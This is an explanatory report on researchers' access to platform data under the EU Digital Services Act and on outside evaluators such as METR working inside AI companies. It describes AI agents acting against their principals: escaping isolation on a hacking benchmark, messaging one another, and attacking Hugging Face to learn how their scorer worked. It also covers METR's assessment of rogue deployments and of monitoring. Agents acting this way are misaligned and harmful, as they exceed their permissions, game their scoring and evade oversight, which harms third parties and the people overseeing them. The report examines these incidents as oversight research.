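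The conditions for public data are fairly light. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data and ask only for what their study needs, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Both academics and staff at non-profit organisations can qualify. The platform must provide access without undue delay, and in real time if technically possible.

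Researchers send requests for public data to the platform, which decides first. If it refuses, they can complain to a regulator or to the Commission. The Commission does not give an opinion on individual cases, but it may act if it suspects a wider pattern. A team that needs posts from the week before an election might therefore not be proved right until long after the vote. For non-public data, a regulator decides and the platform can only ask for changes.

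### One request, from application to publication

Suppose researchers at a German university suspect that a short-video app steers teenagers towards videos about extreme dieting. They want to study its *recommender system*, the software that selects what each user sees next. The company has its EU headquarters in Ireland. The topic qualifies because the law's *systemic risks* include harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. They also include illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections and public security.

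The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) sets out the procedure. This *delegated act* fills in the details of Article 40(4) and took effect on 29 October 2025.

The researchers first have to work out what data the company holds. Each platform must publish a catalogue of its data, but the catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers may ask for data it leaves out. The delegated act lists examples of what they can request, including what individual users saw and did, the data used to personalise those users' recommendations, and the results of tests of new features. The German team might ask for the viewing histories of 20,000 randomly chosen teenage accounts and for any tests of the recommender on that age group. It should also ask for a log of changes to the ranking, which would have been useful in 2020, when Meta altered its news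 feed during the academics' experiment.

The team applies through an online portal to either the German or the Irish regulator. Each member must show that they belong to a research organisation and declare that they have no commercial interests relevant to the project. In the application, the team names its funders and explains why it needs this data and how it will protect the data. For personal data such as viewing histories, the researchers also need a legal basis under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. They must promise to publish their results free of charge.

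If the team applies in Germany, the German regulator makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to the Irish regulator, which makes the final decision because the company is established in Ireland. If the Irish regulator approves the application, it publishes a summary and sends the company a *reasoned request*, which sets the dates and conditions of access. The delegated act does not require it to publish anything about applications it rejects, so the public may never learn which questions it turned down.

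Article 40(5) gives the company 15 days to ask for changes to a data request, on only two grounds. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way of providing the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

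The company might say it does not know its users' real ages. The regulator would ask for evidence and check whether the problem is permanent. If the company already estimates ages to decide which accounts get its teen safety settings, the researchers could use those estimates.

The company might also object that its test results would reveal how the recommender works. The regulator would consider how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether secure access would prevent it. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. The company also cannot block a decision by ignoring the regulator's questions, because the regulator must then decide using the information it has.

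A company that disagrees with the decision can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part, and if the talks fail, its decision stands. Mediation does not take away anyone's right to go to court.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides whether to send a reasoned request | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons and a new date |
| The platform asks for changes | 15 days |
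| The regulator rules on them | 15 days |
| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

If the first stage ends on time and everyone then takes the maximum time allowed, the process takes nearly eight months, or just under five without mediation. That may be acceptable for a three-year study of teenagers, but it is far too slow for a study of an election campaign that has already begun.

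The regulator also decides how the researchers get access. For teenagers' viewing histories, it would probably require a *secure processing environment*, a protected computer system where researchers can analyse the data without receiving a copy. The company or a third party can run it. The regulator must see documents showing that the operator logs access and provides enough computing power for the project. The company has to supply codebooks and other documentation. It may not add rules on deleting data or using standard analysis tools if those rules could hinder the research, unless the regulator's request explicitly includes them.

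The researchers then have to publish, and the delegated act gives the platform no right to review, cut or block their report. But when the regulator sets the conditions of access, it can take into account contract clauses the parties have proposed, including non-disclosure agreements. A platform could try to regain a right of review through such a clause. The regulator would have to allow it, and outsiders might notice because the published summary must include the conditions of access.

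### What the platform still controls

A regulator now decides most of the terms that Meta set for the academics in 2020. The table shows who decides each term under Article 40(4) and how the platform can still influence the decision.

| Term | Who decides | The platform's remaining influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | The regulator | No formal role in vetting |
| The research question | The researchers, within the law's list of systemic risks | No formal role |
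| Which data | The researchers ask and the regulator decides | It can say that it lacks the data or that access is too risky, and propose other data |
| How researchers use the data | The regulator | It suggests conditions in its catalogue and may run the secure system |
| Explanatory documents | The law requires the platform to provide them | It writes them, and can offer alternatives if they would create a serious vulnerability |
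| Publication | The researchers, who must publish | Only what a contract clause allows, if the regulator accepts one |

The platform still knows its own systems far better than researchers or the regulator do. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in September 2026 that the data catalogues were still highly superficial, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (2026). Researchers who want non-public data therefore have to guess what a company might be collecting. Regulators may consult independent experts, which could help when a company says it does not have some data or cannot extract it.

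Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the law nor the delegated act defines "data". She argues that platforms use this gap to narrow the term to predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised numbers. Suppose the company in the dieting study offers a table showing that 1,000 teenagers saw an average of two dieting videos each per week. The average would be the same whether each of them saw two or 20 of them saw 100 each and the others saw none, which is the pattern the researchers are worried about. Researchers who accepted the table as a reasonable substitute for individual histories could not tell these cases apart.

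Researchers have a good answer to such an offer, because the delegated act's examples expressly include what individual users saw. However, these examples are in the act's recitals, which explain the rules but are less binding than its articles, so much will depend on how firmly regulators apply them.

The platforms' concerns about privacy are serious. A viewing history can reveal an illness, a religion or a teenager's sexuality. Removing names may not be enough, because a classmate who remembers a few videos and when someone watched them might find that person's record. Security is a similar concern, because a detailed description of how a platform detects illegal content would help people evade detection.

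During the debate over the rules, platforms argued that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly and should be held accountable if they did. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. This is a fair criticism, but the data is just as sensitive in a researcher's hands. A secure processing environment seems a better answer, because it protects users while allowing individual-level research. If the platform runs the environment, however, it might learn from the access logs what researchers are investigating before they publish.

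TikTok has also made a legal argument, telling TechInformed that loosening its safeguards would put the Digital Services Act and the GDPR "in direct tension". The delegated act removes much of this conflict for non-public data because it treats a reasoned request as a legal obligation on the platform, one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows companies to share personal data. But TikTok was responding to a dispute about public data. Its argument is stronger for such data, because the delegated act does not cover it and collecting thousands of one person's posts can be intrusive even if they are public.

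### Forty-nine applications

By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the procedure opened, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms. The applications covered topics including illegal content, advertising transparency, and AI features.

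AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, applied in the first week for data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. It wanted to know how many people still visit other websites after a search and how many only read the summary. Oliver Marsh, its head of tech research, said in a press release that the details of Google's own risk assessment were "mysterious" and that newspapers and other sites were already losing traffic. Google holds the data that could confirm or refute his claim about traffic.

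*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, September 2026) says that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this investigation. AlgorithmWatch itself has described only a request. On 16 September, less than two weeks after the article appeared, Weller said that regulators had not yet approved any applications for non-public data.

An application submitted on the first day would by then have been with the regulators for about 230 weekdays, almost three times the standard limit, unless they had already rejected it. Weller described several rounds of questions before a regulator considers approval. Applicants need data management plans and formal privacy risk assessments, and must meet recognised information security standards. A study that compares three platforms requires three applications. Researchers outside the EU can apply. Most requests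 end up with the Irish regulator because most of the platforms are established in Ireland.

There is a case for starting slowly, because if the first approved team leaked teenagers' viewing histories, platforms would have a powerful argument against every later request. But the requirements also favour large universities with lawyers and data security staff, and a small organisation may run out of money before it gets an answer.

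The platforms did not reject these applications, since a regulator contacts a platform only after approving an application. The platforms' thin catalogues may have made good applications harder to write. As of mid-September, there was no evidence of how often platforms would claim trade secrets or security risks, or how regulators would respond.

### Fines and court cases

The Commission has been much more active on public data. In July 2024 it announced its preliminary view that X was failing to give researchers access. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the law, charging X €120 million for this and for breaches involving its blue checkmarks and advertisement archive. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law, as reported in MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

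About 17 months passed between the preliminary findings and the fine, and another seven before a plan was approved. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a large platform has good reason to take an investigation seriously. But fines are much less help to a researcher whose project funding runs out while the case is under way.

Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta disputed the findings and pointed to recent changes in its data tools. TikTok said that it had given access to almost 1,000 research teams, but that figure does not show whether the data were complete or how many eligible teams TikTok had turned away.

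The European Commission settled part of the Meta case on 30 November 2026. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes binding commitments on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, but none on researchers' access. AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, made binding commitments on access to public data in June 2025, so the Commission can obtain such commitments without imposing a fine.

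Researchers have also gone to court. In February 2025 a Berlin court issued an interim order requiring X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data before the German election. But a national court's interim order cannot settle the law across the EU. Peers writes in a summary updated in October 2026 that case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a very large platform for breaking the law or must leave enforcement to the Commission. The question matters particularly for public data, because the Commission does not rule on individual refusals.

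AlgorithmWatch and other civil society groups have asked Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube and X for a daily overview of the most viral posts in each EU country, and say they are ready to challenge a refusal. This modest request would be a good test because it concerns posts that huge numbers of people have already seen, so the privacy objection is weaker than for a request covering ordinary users.

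Companies have gone to court over designation, which determines whether Article 40 applies to them. Zalando and Amazon both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed. The porn site Stripchat lost in October 2026, although the Commission had already withdrawn its designation after its user numbers fell. Researchers therefore cannot count on keeping access to a service. Designation also depends on size, so a small app that is unusually harmful to teenagers would fall outside Article 40 however strong the evidence against it.

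### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc reports that OpenAI must comply by the end of November, but the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027. From then on, researchers will be able to request ChatGPT data under Article 40 of the DSA.

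OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. But ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and it is unclear to what extent the designation covers these conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. They also argue that the underlying model's design is relevant in any case, because it affects which sources ChatGPT selects and cites. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the Commission has not yet said whether it agrees.

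The right to public data will probably be less useful for studying a chatbot than for studying a social network. Millions of people can see the same viral post, whereas ChatGPT writes most of its answers for one person in a private conversation. Researchers who want to know what ChatGPT tells people in general will often need non-public data. Conversations about health, work or relationships may be even more sensitive than viewing histories, so a first request might sensibly ask for something narrower, such as how often ChatGPT cites each news site in its answers about an election.

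Researchers can already study AI Overviews under Article 40 because the feature is part of Google Search, which the Commission designated long before it designated ChatGPT. An AI feature does not need its own designation if it is part of a designated service.

Researchers who get data still cannot make a platform run a new experiment. The academics who worked with Meta could change what some users saw, whereas the German team could analyse only what the app had already done. If the company had never tested a version of the recommender with fewer dieting videos, there would be no result to request. The team might still learn something by comparing teenagers' feeds before and after an ordinary update, if the company had logged the change.

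Article 40 also doesn't give vetted researchers the right to attend meetings or interview staff. The German team might find from the records that the company had tested a safer recommender and dropped it. The records might not show why, and the engineers who knew would have no duty to answer the team's questions.

Because the law focuses on designated services, it leaves out much of what AI companies do before release. OpenAI's use of an unreleased model to write its own code is not part of a search engine offered to the public, so a vetted researcher would struggle to obtain records of that use under Article 40. The EU has separate rules for evaluating general-purpose AI models, but the vetting procedure for platform data does not apply to them.

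## What have outside assessors inside AI companies been allowed to see and publish?

Outside evaluators first tested frontier AI models shortly before release, usually with limited access and under non-disclosure agreements. METR, which ran some of the earliest tests, said at the time that it had not had enough access for a proper evaluation.

Testing just before release also comes too late to assess internal deployment, which the EU's rules on platform data largely don't cover either. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) proposed assessing whole companies rather than one model at a time. It would regularly examine each company's risk of losing control of its AI systems and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The first attempt was the *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

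### From four private reports to a public one

METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that these companies used internally could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models. The access included the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which may reveal why an agent did something.

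The companies also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly each company's AI was improving. METR ran its own tests on the shared models and on public ones, and drew on published documents.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose, and could have the rest removed or anonymised. METR wrote the public report from what remained. One week before the planned publication date, it sent the companies a draft and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. After reading their comments, METR made minor corrections and added some information.

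None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because earlier agreements had required it to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval. METR had also redacted an earlier report, its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's Sato said it had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI, and that none of this affected the conclusions.

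The new terms gave METR more control over its conclusions than over what evidence it could publish. If a company's monitors had covered only half of its agents' work, for example, METR could have written that the monitoring was weak, but the company could have kept that figure out of the report. Readers would then have had to rely on METR's judgment of how weak the monitoring was.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make these deployments withstand serious efforts to detect and stop them. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

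### What the pilot left out

Companies could withdraw silently until they approved the use of non-public information in the public report. METR delivered its private report before asking for that approval, which made the option more powerful because a company could read how METR had assessed it before deciding whether to stay.

The option to exit silently also creates doubts about companies that may have done nothing wrong. METR's website lists Amazon, along with the four companies in the report, as a partner in piloting frontier risk assessments. There is probably an ordinary explanation, such as separate work on one of Amazon's models, and nothing shows that Amazon joined this pilot and withdrew. But METR's list of participants would look the same if Amazon had withdrawn silently.

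METR was unusually open about how its relationships with the companies affected the text. It said it contested redactions only for fairly strong reasons, sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

Leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice, but it creates a bias if the writer holds flattering claims to a lower standard. METR does not say whether it applied the same test to those. Readers probably lost more useful information because METR avoided comparing the companies than because it left out claims it couldn't defend. A government deciding which of four companies to inspect first would want to know whose monitoring was weakest, and METR was better placed than any other outsider to tell it.

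METR says in its redaction summary statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That assurance is useful, although METR made the judgment itself and wanted the companies to take part again. METR also says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, which seems right. The pilot showed that four competitors would let the same outsider examine their internal models at the same time and would accept a public report they could not block.

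### Reading a company's risk report before redaction

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. The evaluator's task is narrower in these reviews because the company has already chosen the questions and made its case, but the evaluator can compare the company's public argument with the evidence behind it.

For the first of these reviews, in October 2025, METR (2025) received three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Existing documents are especially useful because no one wrote them with an evaluator in mind. All three still came from Anthropic, so the review depended on its staff answering honestly and withholding nothing important.

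The next review concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people using it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the company's argument and the passages it withheld from the public. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, but that further analysis could improve the report in places. Because Anthropic revised its report during the review, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. This is good practice because a host could otherwise respond to a critical draft by changing the document, leaving readers unable to tell what the reviewer had criticized.

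METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about AI automating AI research. METR (2026) wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

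That review shows that an evaluator with privileged access can publish an unfavourable verdict and be invited back. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in its report, but the report relied heavily on non-public evidence that it only summarised, including the survey and internal tests of AI research skills. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Redaction rules do not solve this problem, because a summary can omit as much as a redaction without leaving a visible gap.

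What readers learn from an outside review also depends on which sections it covers. Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, and METR lists reviews of two sections, on misalignment and on automated research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the most serious disclosure was in another section, on chemical and biological weapons. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this without pressure from METR, but someone who read only METR's two reviews would not have learned of it.

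METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Anthropic had a publication veto over this review but redacted nothing. Two weeks later, METR published a report that Anthropic could not veto but had redacted heavily, leaving readers without most of the important evidence.

A host's veto matters even when the host doesn't use it. The evaluator writes knowing that the host can block the whole report, and readers see only the reports the host didn't block.

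### Employee-like access for six people

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A month earlier, it had promised to strengthen outside assessment. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the six-member team company equipment and a place to work. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This comparison is more informative than "employee-like", because most employees of a large company cannot see most of its secrets. An evaluator with a salesperson's access, for example,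 would learn little about how the company trains its models.

Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Several headlines emphasised the lack of a veto. Boero's headline says the company won't be able to silence the evaluators, which is true of their conclusions but not of everything they find.

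Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of this information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see this information on the public's behalf, then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic hopes this will close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

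This works well for a question such as whether a safeguard exists, because an evaluator can report that it does and leave out the details. It works less well for questions about computing power and training, where the evidence is also the material Anthropic most wants to protect. METR was already working on such a question when Anthropic made its announcement.

Working in a host company's offices and on its equipment has a drawback for evaluators, since the host could in principle monitor how they use its laptops. But the host has good reason to insist on this arrangement, because a company that hands over unreleased training data has to consider the evaluator's security as well as its own. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

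### Eleven weeks on the pace of AI research

METR's best-known work inside Anthropic was about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because faster research could produce more capable models, which might speed up research further and leave less time to find and fix problems.

METR's work began on 12 August 2026, two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and ended on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use its models for free, which METR did mostly to analyse data.

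The team saw a lot of information that AI companies normally keep secret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team also examined staffing figures and employee surveys. But the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Its results are therefore not a fair test of what six people with employee-like access could find, even though the work overlapped for two weeks with the newly announced arrangement.

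For *well-specified tasks*, meaning those with a clear measure of success, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgment to most, but apparently not all, of the METR staff on the project. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

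The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
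| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers statistical noise in one method of analysis, while the wider range shows how much the estimate varies between methods. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

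METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. For example, if a score that used to rise by ten points a year now rose by 20, AI would account for about eight of the ten extra points. METR thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

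AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The headline is fair but omits that the result covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica points out that nobody knows how well the result applies to messier real-world work.

Access to the scores of Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that capability had jumped once and the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models' scores make that argument much harder to defend. Anthropic let METR publish these scores, so outsiders can at least see how they affect the trend.

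### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

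Anthropic said it was removing confidential material that could help other AI developers move faster. There is a safety argument for this, since an evaluator worried that AI research is moving too fast has reason not to publish information that would speed it up. There is also a commercial one, because the same information would help Anthropic's competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular cut.

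METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together with notes in the text, the table covers every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. This is more useful than a single statement that something important is missing, because readers can connect the gaps to particular kinds of evidence. METR acknowledged that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

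According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers can therefore examine the trend in benchmark scores but have little way to check the reasoning about whether it will continue. This is a serious loss because a government deciding how quickly to act needs the forecast at least as much as the past scores.

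Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Someone who saw all of it might be more or less worried than METR. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and prefers a redacted report to none, but wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

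Even a heavily redacted report gave outsiders material for debate. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than, say, more computing power. Anthropic had just said in documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

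Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, so she based this view on the public version and Anthropic's policy, as any outsider could have. Because the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, people could easily disagree about whether the threshold of exactly two had been met. But they were now disagreeing about a published measurement, while before METR's report the public had mostly had to rely on the company's description.

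### Two versions of the same estimate

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which compares METR's findings with what Anthropic had written in August. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the August report, so METR could see where it differed from the public one.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speedup was slightly below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

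METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it made an uncertain estimate look like a firm upper limit on the number that Anthropic's policy uses as a threshold. An outside evaluator with access to only the model, or only the public report, could not have noticed this.

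Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from this review, but the comparison still became public. Its publication is probably the best evidence from these engagements that the company did not use its redaction right simply to avoid embarrassment. METR also agreed with Anthropic on the larger question, considering the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July, the last day the August report covered, to be low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

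Readers of the August report had only Anthropic's wording for nearly 12 weeks, until METR published its review with the correction. If a company's risk report is meant to inform decisions about its current models, an evaluator may need to see it before the public does, or publish comments alongside it.

### How the terms compare

METR took no fee for any of the work in the table below. A dash means that the term is unclear.

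| Engagement | What METR could see or review | Time | Payment | Redaction | Publication veto | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information from four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | No fee, free model access | Each company could remove or anonymise its non-public information | None over the public report | Silent, until a company approved information for release |
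| Review of the misalignment section | One section of Anthropic's August Risk Report | Published 20 October 2026 | No fee | Anthropic redacted nothing | Yes, unused | — |
| Research acceleration assessment | Private Risk Report, internal data and about 15 interviews | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | No fee, free tokens | Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence | None | — |
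| Employee-like access for six people | Internal tools and systems, nearly as much as Anthropic's own risk team | Announced 15 October 2026 | No fee | Anthropic can remove some sensitive information | None | — |

The redaction rights in the first and third rows are almost identical, yet in the Frontier Risk Report METR found hardly any redactions that mattered. The difference probably has more to do with the questions METR was trying to answer than with the companies' goodwill. METR could test for itself whether an agent was capable of harmful actions and publish much of the result, but to find out why Anthropic's research was speeding up, it had to rely on the company's records of training and computing power. A broad redaction right does much more harm when nearly all the evidence belongs to the host than when the observer can produce its own.

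A public announcement also makes it much harder to end an arrangement quietly. After Anthropic said that METR employees were working in its offices, it could hardly have ended the arrangement without anyone asking why. An announcement at the start gives some of the protection that registering a medical trial does.

METR employees also spent short periods at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 to test the systems those companies use to monitor their own AI agents. METR's investigations of incidents involving such agents, by contrast, began after something had gone wrong.

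### Paid evaluators and government institutes

METR can refuse companies' money because donors support it generously. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. Few evaluators can afford to refuse companies' money, and Anthropic has made a very different arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff directly. They can also report incidents and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

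Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Each company's share would average at least $200 million a year, well above what METR raised in its half-year of fundraising. This money could pay for many more evaluators than donations can, and a shortage of qualified people may soon limit evaluation as much as a lack of access does.

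The obvious weakness is that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged this and said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as useful experience, and it probably is, but it also gives Accenture a commercial interest in its clients' trust in AI products. Anthropic's announcement says no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so the value of Accenture's work will depend on terms the two companies were still working out.

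Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and in October was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Several evaluators with different specialities could cover more of a risk report than METR's two sections. They would also make it harder for a host to dismiss an unwelcome finding as one organisation's opinion, as long as the host did not send the hardest questions to the friendliest evaluator. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with Transluce, which adds a second host and another body of unpublished evidence.

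Government institutes have also tested models before release. METR is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, and belongs to a consortium set up by NIST, the US standards agency. These links let officials draw on METR's expertise, but do not by themselves entitle anyone in government to see what Anthropic redacted.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. The work inside Anthropic is weakest on repeatability. Another team could rerun METR's analysis of the published benchmark scores, but it would need Anthropic's permission to see the redacted evidence and check METR's reading of it.

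## How independent were the outside investigations of AI agent incidents?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their instructions did not allow this. Many of the agents' tasks could not be solved in the intended way, and the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked.

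Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the outside account of the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and worked for METR on contract.

An incident investigation differs from a planned assessment because the host already knows roughly what went wrong, holds nearly all the records and may be sued over the incident. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

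### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, about two weeks after the attack ended. They planned to spend two days at the company's offices, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for two days each time. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

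The agreement set seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What reasoning did they give, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
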